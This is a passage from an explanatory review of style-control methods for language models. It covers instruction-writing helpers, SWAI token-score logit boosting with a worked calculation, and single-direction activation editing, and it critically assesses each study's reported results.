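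The measure favors the helper because its input is the same vector that the output is meant to match. Kim and Jurgens repeated the test with LUAR and another style model, and their method still did best. No people judged the results, all the texts were answers to online questions, and a model with 8 billion weights may be unusually bad at imitating a sample directly.

Because the helper outputs its instructions as ordinary text, the shop could run the helper on a clerk's emails and paste the instructions into a closed model's prompt. The shop could also read the instructions first and delete any it disliked.

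### Word counts in place of a trained helper

SWAI, the method that An and colleagues tested against GeDi and DExperts, needs no trained helper. It starts from texts that people have sorted into classes, such as formal and casual, and counts how often each token appears in each class. Each token's score is the difference between its log odds in the two classes, divided by the standard error of that difference.

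Suppose the shop has 10,000 tokens of formal text and 10,000 of casual text. "Requests" appears 40 times in the formal text and 5 times in the casual, while "hereby" appears 8 times and once. Both are about eight times as common in formal text, so the difference is about 2.08 for each. Leaving out a smoothing term that handles rare tokens, the scores are

requests: 2.08 / √(1/40 + 1/5) = 4.4

hereby: 2.08 / √(1/8 + 1/1) = 2.0

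"Requests" gets the higher score because there is more evidence for it. At each step, the software takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies their weight by e¹·⁵, or about 4.5. If the model gives "requests" a probability of 0.2 and none of the other likely words is among those 50, the probability of "requests" rises to 0.53.

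When Llama 3.1 8B had to write at one of three reading levels, SWAI produced the right level 84.5% of the time, while prompting, GeDi and DExperts all stayed below 40%. For politeness, SWAI reached 77.2%, and the next best method, DExperts, reached 69%. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points, so the effect depended on the word statistics and not just on disturbing the model.

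Three human judges correctly identified the intended reading level of 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate texts and 73% of advanced texts. These rates are well above the 33% expected by chance, but judging from the percentages, they seem to have read only about 17 texts per level.

The comparison with prompting is weak, because a chat model asked for simple English would probably do much better than these Llama models, which had no instruction training. Accuracy on reading level also depends on the steering strength. It was only 64.7% at a strength of 1.0, and it was also lower at 2.0 and 2.5 than at 1.5. An and colleagues chose 1.5 as their default after seeing these results, so the headline figure is somewhat optimistic. The comparison with GeDi and DExperts is more useful, since it suggests that counting words can sometimes replace training a helper. Like those helpers, though,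 SWAI does not work with most closed models.

### One direction for each style

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, work on the model's activations. They ran 10,000 requests through a model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that asked for a style such as poetic. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction for that style, r, which they scale to a length of one. They then edit the matrices that write each layer's results:

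W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The product rᵀW measures how much a layer contributes along the style direction. With an α of 1.2, a contribution of 0.5 along that direction becomes 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, and everything at right angles to it stays the same. This edit changes the weights without any training. Scaling the activations while the model runs could have the same effect without changing the weights, but it still needs access to the model's internals.

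The table shows averages for Llama 3 8B over eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 judged both style and overall quality.

| Method | In the requested style | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Edit with the best α for each style | 95% | 7.13 |
| Edit with α = 1.0 | 45% | 5.23 |

The paper says the edit produces substantially better adherence than system prompts, but in its own figures the system prompt scores slightly higher on both measures. The figures also show that the edit is sensitive to α, since the best values were mostly between 1.1 and 1.4. Accuracy on a test of truthful answers fell from 59.1% to 55.6% after the edit.

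The edit did better than a system prompt with mixed styles. Adding the directions for pessimistic and poetic produced text in both styles 95% of the time, compared with 75% when a system prompt described a mixed style. In long conversations, the edited model kept its style throughout. The model with a system prompt lost its style at about the 36th turn, because the test software deleted the oldest text, including the system prompt, once the conversation passed 8,192 tokens. A chat program that always keeps the system prompt would avoid that failure.

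The system prompt's 99% score here and the near-zero scores for imitating reviewers come from very different tasks. "Poetic" and "French" are named styles that a model has already learned and a judge can easily recognize. The edit is also limited by what the model has learned, because it strengthens existing patterns. When Xu and Sheng tried to use it to create the persona of a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids, the edited model was inconsistent and lacked the expertise that an ordinary prompt brought out.
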